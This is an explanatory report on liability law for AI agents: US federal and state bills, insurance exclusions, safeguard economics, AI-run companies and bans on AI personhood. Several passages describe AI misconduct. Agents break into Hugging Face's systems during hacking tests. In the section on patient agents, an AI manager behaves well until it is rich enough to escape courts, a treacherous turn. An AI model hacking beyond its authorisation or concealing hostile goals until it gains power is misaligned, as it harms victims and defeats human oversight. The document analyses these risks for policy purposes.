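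Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, takes a position between the two. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that he praised the common law to senators as flexible enough for new situations, and also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. That flexibility can produce inconsistent rulings, because courts develop the law one dispute at a time and may disagree. AI Frontiers' commentary *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) argues that judges and state legislators lack the tools to make the results consistent. A firm signing a contract for an agent this month can't wait for an appeals court to decide which losses it will bear.

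### Three federal proposals

| Proposal | Who could pay | For what | Is reasonable care a defence? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators | Hacking by an agent | In effect, yes | Announced October 1, 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm that their agents cause to third parties | No | Discussion draft, October 7, 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and sometimes deployers | Injury, property damage, financial loss and other harm | Yes for design and warnings; no for dangerous defects or broken promises | Introduced September 29, 2025 |

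Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act. Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, says they "announced" the bill, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, says it was introduced.

The bill would amend the CFAA, the federal hacking law. A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), summarises its tests for liability. An operator would face civil and criminal liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said executives might go to prison.

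The test for developers may be the most disputed part. Before the announcement, Hawley had spoken of liability for "reckless" design, which usually means ignoring a known risk. A "should have known" test could also cover developers who were only careless, and prison is a severe penalty for that.

This bill would fill the gap that the Hugging Face intrusion exposed. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, so it could hardly deny knowing about that ability, and the dispute would be over whether its isolated test environment was a reasonable safeguard. The bill would not help the wholesaler, because its agent didn't hack anyone.

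Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) proposal as a discussion draft, according to the release carried by Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) says in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it aims to make it easier for third parties to sue. A stranger whose booking system the agent had broken into would count as a third party, but the wholesaler probably wouldn't, because it chose the agent and put it to work.

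Other proposals are further from becoming federal law. A New Jersey bill, A5607, would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if they took all reasonable care. It has been in the Assembly Appropriations Committee since October 19 (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, has written a model bill that would impose strict liability on frontier developers and give victims six years to sue after discovering an injury. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a broader draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

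### What the AI LEAD Act would do for the wholesaler

Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act with Hawley, and it went to the Judiciary Committee (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025). PolicyRisk, a bill tracker, lists Peter Welch as another cosponsor since March 2026.

The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* treats AI systems as products and gives a claimant four ways to hold a developer liable:

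- It didn't take reasonable care in the design, and a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.
- It didn't take reasonable care to give adequate instructions or warnings.
- It made an express promise about the product that turned out to be untrue.
- It sold the product in a defective condition that was unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse. Here the developer is liable even if it "exercised all possible care".

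Two other provisions would help the wholesaler a lot. One defines "harm" to include financial injury, so the rule against recovering purely financial losses would no longer block its claim. The other prevents a developer from enforcing a contract term that "unreasonably limits liability", which would put the builder's $18,000 cap in doubt.

However, it isn't clear that the wholesaler could sue. The bill defines a claimant as any "person", including a corporation, and its main sections refer to harm to a "business or consumer". But the section that creates the right to sue gives it to attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. Durbin and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, doesn't resolve this, since it mentions "private actors" in one place and individuals in another. Congress could fix this by adding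 a few words to the bill.

If the wholesaler could sue, it would argue that the builder should have required approval before the first payment to a new account, which is a cheap and obvious alternative design. The builder would reply that the bill requires the defect to exist "at the time of sale or distribution", and the false bank details arrived three months later. The better view is that the weakness was there from the start, because the agent would have trusted any account number in its memory. But when an agent changes every day, courts will often have to separate what the developer sold from what the agent picked up afterwards.

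The bill doesn't define "defective" for the fourth route, so how strict that route is depends on how judges interpret the word. If they ask whether a reasonable developer would have chosen a safer design, the test will be much like negligence. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) also points out that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects, where strict liability is best established.

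A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It would also be liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or outside the court's reach, and could then try to recover the money from that developer. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, the bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier. The wholesaler could therefore still sue over the theft, provided it did so within the bill's four-year limit.

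### Who buys a $6,000 safeguard?

Liability rules also affect how much companies spend on preventing harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $6,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $180,000 loss from 5 percent to 1 percent. The expected yearly loss falls by $7,200, from $9,000 to $1,800, so the safeguard is worth buying for a company that would be liable for the loss.

A company that bears only a share of the loss, *s*, gets only that share of the saving. If the safeguard costs *B* and reduces the probability of a loss *L* from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the company gains by buying it only if:

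*s* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *B*

| What the company would pay after a loss | Its yearly saving from the safeguard | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|
| All $180,000 | $7,200 | Yes |
| Half, or $90,000 | $3,600 | No |
| $18,000, the cap in the builder's contract | $720 | No |

The company will buy the safeguard only if it bears more than five sixths of the loss. If the wholesaler and the builder each bear half, neither will buy it alone, even though it would leave them $1,200 a year better off in total.

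They could solve this by contract. If each paid $3,000 towards the safeguard, each would save $3,600. But this works only if both know about the risk and each can check that the other has done its part. A stranger whom the agent might harm can't negotiate with them in advance, and so depends much more on the law.

The cost of a safeguard can also depend on who buys it. The builder could add one approval step to its software for every customer, while each customer would have to pay for its own version. This is a reason to make the builder bear the loss, unless customers use the agent in such different ways that a single safeguard wouldn't suit them.

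### Where negligence and strict liability differ

Now suppose the same $180,000 loss would fall on an outsider. If courts had perfect information, negligence and strict liability would both lead the company to buy the safeguard. Under negligence, a company that skipped it would face expected liability of $9,000 a year, more than the safeguard's $6,000 cost. The rules would differ only in who bore the remaining 1 percent risk, an expected loss of $1,800 a year. The outsider would bear it under negligence, because the company had taken reasonable care, and the company would bear it under strict liability.

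Courts can easily see whether an agent had an approval step, but it is much harder for them to tell whether its developer should have spent another few weeks testing how it uses old memories. Suppose $1,000 of extra testing a year would cut the remaining risk from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. The expected saving is $1,440, so the testing is worthwhile. But if no court would notice that the testing was missing, a negligence rule gives the developer no reason to pay for it. Strict liability does give the developer a reason, because the developer pays for every loss.

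The rules also affect how much a company uses its agents. Suppose a firm with four careful agents considers adding a fifth, which would earn it $1,000 a year but cause outsiders an expected loss of $1,800 a year. Under negligence, the firm would owe nothing as long as it took reasonable care, so it would add the agent. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $800 a year, so it wouldn't add the agent. The economist Steven Shavell explained this difference in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* in 1980. It is especially relevant to AI agents because a firm can copy software in seconds.

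Strict liability can also deter too much. If the fifth agent provided $3,000 a year in benefits to people who paid nothing for them, society would be better off with it. Herbosch raises this concern about discouraging products with wide benefits.

The argument about use is weaker when the customer is the victim. The wholesaler already bears most of its own losses, so it has good reason to limit what its agent does. If the builder had to repay every loss in full, the wholesaler might stop making $15 phone calls to check new bank details. Courts can avoid this by reducing damages when the claimant was careless. The AI LEAD Act doesn't mention such a reduction, so courts would have to decide whether state rules on shared fault apply.

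Ramakrishnan, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, proposes expanding negligence liability instead. Developers would owe a duty of care for financial and emotional injuries when a model behaves much like a human who commits a serious wrong. Courts would also apply a "malfunction" rule from product liability law. If a model did something closely resembling a crime, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect, a jury could hear the case without further proof of carelessness.

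These changes would answer part of Weil's complaint. After an agent broke into a computer, the victim could take the case to a jury even if nobody could show which step in the agent's training went wrong. The changes fit the wholesaler's case less well. Its agent acted like a clerk fooled by a thief, and a jury might not regard that as a malfunction.

### Would developers stop looking for risks?

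Ramakrishnan also warns of "limitations and pathologies" in using tort law to govern AI. One danger is that liability may discourage developers from investigating risks. If a developer tests its agent and finds that it trusts false bank details, a claimant's lawyers can demand the test report. The report does little harm if the developer fixes the problem, but a fix might take a year. In that case the report is evidence that the developer sold a product it knew to be unsafe, so a cautious lawyer might advise against running the test.

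Both the AI LEAD Act and the Hawley–Murphy bill use a "knew or should have known" standard to discourage developers from staying deliberately ignorant of risks. This works for familiar risks but is much less effective for new ones, because a claimant has to show that a reasonable developer would have discovered a risk nobody had looked for.

Strict liability reduces the problem, because a developer that must pay for harm regardless of fault benefits from finding cheap ways to prevent it. But a damaging report could still help to prove a defect or persuade a jury to award punitive damages.

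Disclosure duties address this more directly. If the law requires tests and incident reports, a developer can't protect itself by not looking for problems. California, New York and Illinois already have such laws for the largest developers, though they cover much bigger dangers than payment fraud.

Legislators could also limit how claimants use the results of incident investigations. NTIA's *Liability rules and standards*, a US government discussion of AI accountability, asks whether companies that disclose incidents should get safe harbours, which protect them from some liability. US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of an air crash out of damages suits, but lets the parties use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI would encourage developers to investigate while still letting victims use the evidence. A complete exemption would go too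 far because, as NTIA notes, people harmed by AI already have trouble getting proof.

### Free models and companies that can't pay

Developers of open-weight models have a different complaint. They may earn nothing from a model that anyone can download, and afterwards they can't withdraw it, change it or see how people use it. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have written to policymakers opposing a ban on such models, arguing that open models strengthen defence and transparency. Hugging Face, for example, used one to analyse the attack on its servers.

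The AI LEAD Act gives developers limited protection when someone else modifies their model. A developer isn't strictly liable for harm "solely caused by" a substantial modification, but a change counts as one only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. People routinely strip the safety training from open models, so a court might decide that any developer should anticipate it. The Future of Life Institute's (2026) companion bill on product liability is similarly weak because it protects the developer only if the alteration was "unforeseeable".

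Axios uses the example of a business that builds a paid agent on a free model that a cloud company hosts to show how hard it is to divide liability. The business seems the best choice to bear most losses, because it earns the money, decides what the agent can access and can stop it. This works less well when the model itself has a dangerous ability that the business had no reason to suspect. Legislators could keep the original developer liable for harm from that ability. They could also exempt hobbyists and academic researchers from strict liability.

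Neither negligence nor strict liability gives a company with too little money to pay damages enough reason to buy the safeguard. Suppose a small builder has only $20,000. It can't lose more than that, whatever a court awards, so the safeguard saves it only $800 a year and it won't spend $6,000 on it.

Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive. An insurer that covers the full $180,000 expects to pay $9,000 a year without the safeguard and $1,800 with it. If the insurer can check that the safeguard is in place, it can offer a discount of about $7,200, and the builder will buy the safeguard. If the law required only $100,000 of cover, the discount and the reduction in the builder's own expected losses would total $4,800, which is too little to persuade the builder to buy it.

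Insurers may find it hard to check how safe each builder's agents are. If they charge every builder the same premium, insurance compensates victims but gives builders no reason to make their agents safer. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report* (2025) calls for more research on combining different approaches to AI liability, which seems wise because the approaches depend on each other so much.

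Very large losses need more than ordinary insurance, because they could bankrupt the insurer too. For example, each large US nuclear plant must buy $500 million of private cover, and if an accident causes more damage than that, all the operators contribute to a shared fund. Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages after smaller incidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so that a developer pays for some of the risk while it still has money. But a jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen. Another proposal is to make agents hold their own assets, which would also require a change in their legal status.

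### What insurers cover in 2026

No US law requires the wholesaler to insure its agent, and its ordinary policies may not cover what the agent does. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. A narrower one, CG 40 48, removes cover only for defamation and similar harms. The definition of generative AI covers systems that learn from data and can create text or other responses, so it would include the model in the wholesaler's agent.

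These forms apply to general liability insurance, which protects a firm against other people's claims. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, has drafted a wider exclusion for policies that cover claims against directors or over professional mistakes. It applies to claims arising from almost any use of AI by anyone. A firm with that exclusion could lose cover for a claim arising from a supplier's use of AI, even if the firm had no agents itself.

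The wholesaler's crime policy is more likely to help, since the wholesaler lost its own money to a thief. Courts have disagreed about whether older "computer fraud" cover includes payments a company makes after receiving a false email. In 2018 a federal appeals court ordered Travelers to cover American Tooling Center, which had sent about $834,000 to a thief posing as one of its suppliers. Two years earlier, another appeals court had ruled for the insurer in a similar case brought by Apache, an oil company.

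Many insurers now sell separate cover for this kind of fraud, usually with a lower limit. Suppose the wholesaler's policy pays up to $100,000 for each event. All four payments came from the same false entry, so the insurer would probably treat them as one event, leaving the wholesaler at least $80,000 short.

The wholesaler's insurance might also pay nothing. Some policies require the firm to confirm new bank details by phone, and nobody at the wholesaler did. Others cover losses only when a fraudster misleads an "employee", and PA-0417 isn't one. The firm should ask its insurer to add authorised software to that definition before giving an agent access to its bank account.

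A few companies sell policies designed for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In April 2025, Armilla launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London insurance market. It pays when an AI system performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment, for example if a chatbot's accuracy drops from 95 percent to 85 percent. A policy like this is easier to price than one covering every mistake, because the insurer has measured how well the system performed at the start. But it might not cover the wholesaler's loss, since the agent retrieved the account number from its memory accurately.

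AIUC, the company behind the quarterly agent tests now offered with SOC 2 reports, links insurance to its AIUC-1 standard. The standard includes limits on the tools an agent can use, logs of its activity and regular attempts to make it misbehave. Cyber insurers already set similar requirements, and often make firms protect employees' logins with a second check, such as a code sent to a phone.

A persistent agent can change partway through a year-long insurance policy. An insurer might test the wholesaler's agent and set a premium in month one, and the wholesaler might then replace the agent's model in month six. The wholesaler should report the change and ask the insurer to confirm in writing that the policy still applies. Otherwise, the insurer may argue after a loss that it never agreed to cover the new model.

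## Should an agent have a legal entity of its own?

A court can't make an AI agent pay damages, partly because the agent owns nothing. Some legal scholars and Delaware officials want to let agents run companies that have their own money to lose. Their proposals are easy to confuse with the claim that AI systems deserve rights.

### Moral status, legal duties and legal entities

A being has moral status if its interests matter for their own sake, as an animal's do. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that human-like rights require a lasting consciousness with good and bad experiences, and that current neural networks are unlikely to have one. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about how to tell whether a system is conscious.

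The law could place duties on an agent even if the agent had no rights and owned nothing. If an agent breaks into a computer today, a court has to ask which person or company broke the law. If the agent had duties of its own, the court could call the agent's own act unlawful.

A legal entity can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. A company can do this without having feelings. Hoel and Aguirre note that scholars traditionally credit the idea of a legal entity to Pope Innocent IV, whose 1250 commentary described monasteries as fictional persons. A monastery had certain rights, but they differed in kind from a human's because it had no soul.

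The case for letting an agent run a company can therefore be purely practical. Arbel and colleagues say their argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

### How an algorithmic corporation would work

Arbel and colleagues call their proposed entity an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Humans would own it and AI systems would run it. No legislature has created one. Suppose the wholesaler, instead of running its own agent, hired an A-corp owned by the people behind the company that built the agent:

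1. The owners register the A-corp and put in $20,000. The register names them, and a sale takes effect only once the register records it.
2. The A-corp gets an identification number and a private key. The register publishes the matching public key.
3. The owners give the private key to an AI manager, which can then spend the A-corp's money, sign contracts and settle lawsuits.
4. The manager gives other AI systems narrower permissions. It might let one ask for quotes but not spend anything, and let another approve purchases of up to $100.
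5. When one of these systems makes a request, the bank or supplier checks its signature and permissions against the register. A request outside the permissions fails.
6. If the A-corp causes harm, the victim sues it and collects from its assets.

An ordinary company can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee acted outside the scope of the job. An A-corp would not have this defense, because the law would treat every act with a valid credential as the A-corp's own. A victim wouldn't need to work out whether one AI system or many copies had been involved. But the rule is harsh if someone steals the credential, because, read literally, it would make the A-corp liable for whatever the thief did.

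Arbel and colleagues don't think voluntary adoption would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with its operator, and some buyers and sellers prefer not to know who they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents to act through A-corps when they do anything significant in public, and require businesses to check the credentials. A lighter version would cover only risky fields such as finance and healthcare.

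### Why would an A-corp obey the law?

Legal penalties work best on an actor whose goals are fairly stable, a property Arbel and colleagues call thick identity. They expect A-corps to develop stable goals without anyone inspecting the AI systems inside. An agent needs money to pursue any goal and computing power to run at all, and the A-corp would hold both.

An AI manager would therefore be careful about sharing control. In one of their examples, a copy of Claude runs an A-corp and is booking a flight to Istanbul. A second copy, instructed to book a flight to Copenhagen, asks to join. The first copy could let the second look up taxi fares to the airport but not spend anything, and widen its permissions later. If the first copy gave the second full control, the second could spend everything on its own goal. The first would have no legal remedy, because the law wouldn't recognise it as separate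 from the A-corp.

Some managers would misjudge this, and their A-corps would lose money until they could no longer pay for computing power. The A-corps that survived would mostly be those whose AI systems worked towards the same goals. Damages would have a similar effect, because a manager that expected a lawsuit to shrink its budget would have a reason to prevent the harm.

This is plausible for an A-corp that expects to trade for years, but much less so for an agent that only has to finish one short task, because it loses little if a court seizes the assets months after the task is done.

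Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an A-corp's human owners might take all its assets as dividends and close it. They suggest that owners of a successful A-corp might instead pay the AI a kind of salary by letting it spend some of the money on its own goals. Many owners would presumably refuse to fund goals they hadn't chosen, and a fine would then hurt the owners more than the AI.

Another weakness of selection is that it favours A-corps that keep their money, whether or not they obey the law. An A-corp that harms strangers without getting caught would do at least as well as a careful competitor. Each badly run A-corp might also injure several people before it went bankrupt.

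Incentives also don't correct a mistake the agent hasn't noticed. An AI manager with assets to protect would have had good reason to spend $15 on a call to confirm supplier 212's new bank details, but only if it had doubted the account number in its memory.

### Who would pay the other $160,000?

Suppose a court orders the A-corp to repay the wholesaler's loss of $180,000. The A-corp has $20,000, so $160,000 remains unpaid. Arbel and colleagues would start with limited liability, under which owners can lose only what they put in. They argue that this would encourage people to use A-corps, and that making owners pay for harm they couldn't have prevented doesn't deter anyone.

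Owners could leave the A-corp with almost no assets. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already make a company's owners pay personally ("pierce the veil") if the company has too little capital, or if the owners mix its money with their own or use it for fraud. People who carelessly built a harmful agent, or told it to do wrong, could also be liable directly. Arbel and colleagues want courts to use these powers readily, and would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it.

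Past cases are less reassuring. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi injured a pedestrian. According to the lawsuit, its owner had split the business into ten companies, most with two taxis each and only the minimum insurance of $10,000 per taxi. New York's highest court held that this wasn't enough to make the owner pay personally, and said requiring more insurance was up to the legislature. The owner of an AI business could split it up the same way. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital costs to discourage this, but a $20,000 deposit wouldn't discourage it much.

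A legislature could require more capital or make the owners liable for whatever the A-corp can't pay. The last column of the table shows what the A-corp and its owners would save each year by buying the $6,000 safeguard, which cuts the yearly risk of the loss by four percentage points.

| Rule | A-corp pays | Owners pay | Left unpaid | Yearly saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability, $20,000 in assets | $20,000 | Nothing | $160,000 | $800 |
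| Minimum capital of $100,000 | $100,000 | Nothing | $80,000 | $4,000 |
| Minimum capital of $180,000 | $180,000 | Nothing | Nothing | $7,200 |
| Owners liable, with $100,000 of their own | $20,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 | $4,800 |
| Owners liable, with ample money | $20,000 | $160,000 | Nothing | $7,200 |

A minimum of $100,000 would help the wholesaler after a theft, but the A-corp would still save less than the safeguard costs.

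A capital rule also has to apply continuously, because an A-corp could otherwise deposit $180,000 on its first day and pay it out to the owners a month later. If the owners could earn 5 percent more by investing that money elsewhere, keeping it in the A-corp would cost them $9,000 a year, which is more than the safeguard costs. Compulsory insurance would probably be cheaper.

Holding the owners liable seems fairer in this example than Arbel and colleagues' general argument suggests. The people behind the A-corp also control the company that built the agent, and could have required approval before the first payment to a new account. The case for protecting them would be stronger if no reasonable precaution could have prevented the harm.

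### Patient agents and rich companies

An AI manager might behave well for years and then turn against people once it controlled enough money. AI safety researchers call this a treacherous turn, and A-corps could hasten it by giving AI systems a lawful way to build up wealth. Arbel and colleagues reply that a misaligned agent (one whose goals conflict with what people want) would seek resources anyway, and that courts can see and seize what an A-corp owns. A legal route to wealth would also make turning against people less attractive. Other A-corps would have reason to help stop one that did, since they would profit from orderly trade.

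The reply works better for ordinary misconduct than for a treacherous turn. The threat of seizure works only while courts can carry it out, and a patient agent would wait until they couldn't. Other A-corps might not help if they ran on the same model as the agent and shared its goals. Arbel and colleagues seem aware of this last problem, because they suggest voters could require developers to train models in different ways.

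A-corps might also shift economic power to AI without breaking any law. If they outcompeted human firms for long enough, people could end up with little property or influence. Arbel and colleagues respond that without A-corps, the profits from automation may go to the few companies that develop the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who had lost their jobs. They could also keep A-corps out of critical sectors, or let them grow only if they had a good record.

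Hoel and Aguirre reject AI-run companies altogether. They think almost any rights for AI would start a slide towards a "rights monster" that disempowers humans, and they want natural persons to stay in control of AI systems. There is a fairly clear place to stop, since the right to own a warehouse doesn't bring a right to vote. But Arbel and colleagues rely on voters to restrain the A-corps, and rich companies already influence politics through lobbying and donations. A law could forbid A-corps to spend money on politics, though in the United States that might conflict with *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that protects corporate political spending.

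### Duties without a company

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating AI agents as "legal actors", which would have duties but no property rights or any other rights. The law would treat an agent's acts as its own, and a court could judge whether they broke a rule. Developers and principals would have to make sure their agents refused illegal instructions. The paper answers the objection that an agent is just a tool by describing a knife that could tell it was about to be used for murder and could retract its blade. It would be reasonable to require such a knife to retract.

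A legislature could avoid creating a new legal category by asking whether a human who did the same thing as the agent would have broken the law. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, gives several reasons to prefer placing duties on the agents themselves. Agents may soon do things no human could, such as dealing with hundreds of people at once or erasing their own memory, and a jury would struggle to imagine a human doing the same. The comparison also fails for rules written only for AI. Finally, an employer is liable for an employee's wrong only if the employee committed one, so a victim using that rule against an agent's principal would first need to show that the agent had breached a duty.

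Many crimes require intent, which some scholars think AI systems can't have. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could treat intention as a disposition to pursue a particular goal and avoid whatever would frustrate it. Under that definition, a court might have been able to find that the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion meant to break in, but this wouldn't show that anyone at OpenAI intended it.

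It is unclear whether developers can build agents that reliably obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 applied legal rules correctly 82.2 percent of the time, while models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2 percent of the time. Those models are now old, and knowledge of the law is probably the smaller problem, because an agent could know that an act was illegal and do it anyway. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) points out that deep learning doesn't produce conventional code, so nobody can reduce a model's behaviour to fixed rules.

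O'Keefe and colleagues also point out that enslaved people are the main historical example of beings with legal duties but no rights. They reject slavery as a model for anything, but wonder whether a society that relied heavily on AI agents could withhold rights from them indefinitely.

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture of Blycha and colleagues treats an agent as a legal object, more like a registered ship than a person. An independent register would link each agent to one or more identified people or companies. The agent would also carry "smart legal instruments", legal documents that software can check whenever the agent acts and that could take account of the law in force at that moment. A payment system would then check whether the wholesaler had validly authorised PA-0417 to pay, as well as whether PA-0417 had a working key. The design is also meant to settle who owns the data and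 other value an agent produces, which liability rules don't address.

US law has recognised contracts made by software since 1999 without such infrastructure, so Blycha and colleagues go too far in calling it a precondition for any economy with both human and machine participants to keep working. A smart legal instrument, like a payment mandate, can stop a payment to a fraudster only if it specifies the right account number.

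| | A-corp | Law-following AI | Autonomy Under Law Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal position of the agent | It runs a company that is a legal person | It has duties but needs no rights | It is a registered object linked to a person or company |
| Who pays for harm | The A-corp, and sometimes its owners | People and companies, under liability rules | The linked person or company, if the law makes them liable |
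| Effect on the four payments | Gives the manager a reason to check the account | None, because paying an invoice is legal | Stops them only if the document names the right account |

Anyone harmed by the wholesaler's own agent can already sue the wholesaler, so a separate company for the agent would do little except limit what the victim could collect. A reliable record of who authorized the agent would be more useful. The argument for an A-corp is stronger when the agent's human principal is dead, abroad or impossible to find, but in those cases probably nobody will have registered an A-corp.

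### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware is the US state closest to trying something like an A-corp. In July 2026, its Secretary of State and the head of Norm Ai, which makes AI compliance software, set out a plan for an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*). In their Fortune (2026) commentary, they argue that a ban on AI-run companies wouldn't work and that a legal identity would create "a defined target" for responsibility and damages.

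An AI agent would direct the AIC's daily business. The AIC could buy and sell property, take on obligations and go to court under its own name at the agent's direction, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*. The AIC would have a single human or corporate member, who would be protected from liability only under certain conditions. AICs would operate in a "sandbox", a supervised trial with looser rules. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reports that supporters expect the trial to provide data for later legislation.

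The Innovation Attorney says in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company* that a contract signed by the agent would bind the AIC only if the agent's compliance system could prove that the agent had acted within its authority. An A-corp, by contrast, would be bound by any order with a valid credential. The AIC rule protects the company at the expense of its trading partners, since a supplier could deliver $45,000 of goods and then find that the order wasn't binding. The rule would also increase demand for compliance systems, which is a reason to be cautious about Norm Ai's part in drafting the bill.

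Delaware's draft bill of June 2, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), would need a three-fifths vote of all members in each house to pass. On October 26, US House Oversight Committee chair James Comer asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). The plan was still a proposal on November 19 (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026), and the legislature is unlikely to take it up before 2027.

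### States that bar AI personhood

Other states have instead passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). It listed Tennessee's bill as still pending in June 2026, but *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* counts Tennessee as the fourth state to pass one. In November, Hoel and Aguirre counted "at least four".

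*Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024) forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469*, which is still a bill, would also declare AI systems nonsentient. Oklahoma's House passed a bill on AI consciousness by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel has proposed a law to confirm that AI isn't a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

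*Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* criticises legislators for trying to settle a scientific question by statute. That criticism applies to declarations that AI can't be conscious, but less to a rule on who can own property, which legislatures have to decide anyway and can later change.

A ban on AI personhood may not prevent an AI from running a company, because in an A-corp or an AIC the legal person is the company and the AI only manages it. Tennessee and Wyoming already recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, a type of business that software can govern. A state that wanted to keep AI out of management would have to prohibit this explicitly, as Ohio's bill would.

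Courts usually settle questions about a company's internal management under the law of the state where it was formed. Technical.ly explains that under this "internal affairs doctrine", a company run by AI could operate nationwide even if only one state allowed it. Delaware's choice could therefore matter in Idaho and Utah too, unless courts there decided that recognising such a company would violate state law.

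### Europe's electronic persons and the UK Law Commission

In February 2017, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution on robotics that asked the European Commission to consider, for the long run, giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The resolution also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

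In a 2018 open letter, more than 150 experts objected that a company has humans behind it to represent and direct it, while the proposed electronic person might not. The Commission didn't adopt the idea. In 2019 its expert group found no need for it, because existing people and companies could bear responsibility for the harm. In October 2020 the Parliament itself said that legal personality for AI systems wasn't necessary. Neither the EU AI Act nor the revised Product Liability Directive creates electronic persons.

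The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on legal reform, returned to the question in a July 2025 discussion paper. It was concerned about harms for which no person or company would be liable, and described legal personality for AI as perhaps the most radical option. Legal personality might fill these gaps in liability, but developers might also use AI systems to avoid liability themselves. The Law Commission thought that current systems might not be advanced enough to justify the change, but that rapid progress made it worth discussing. The paper did not propose reforms.
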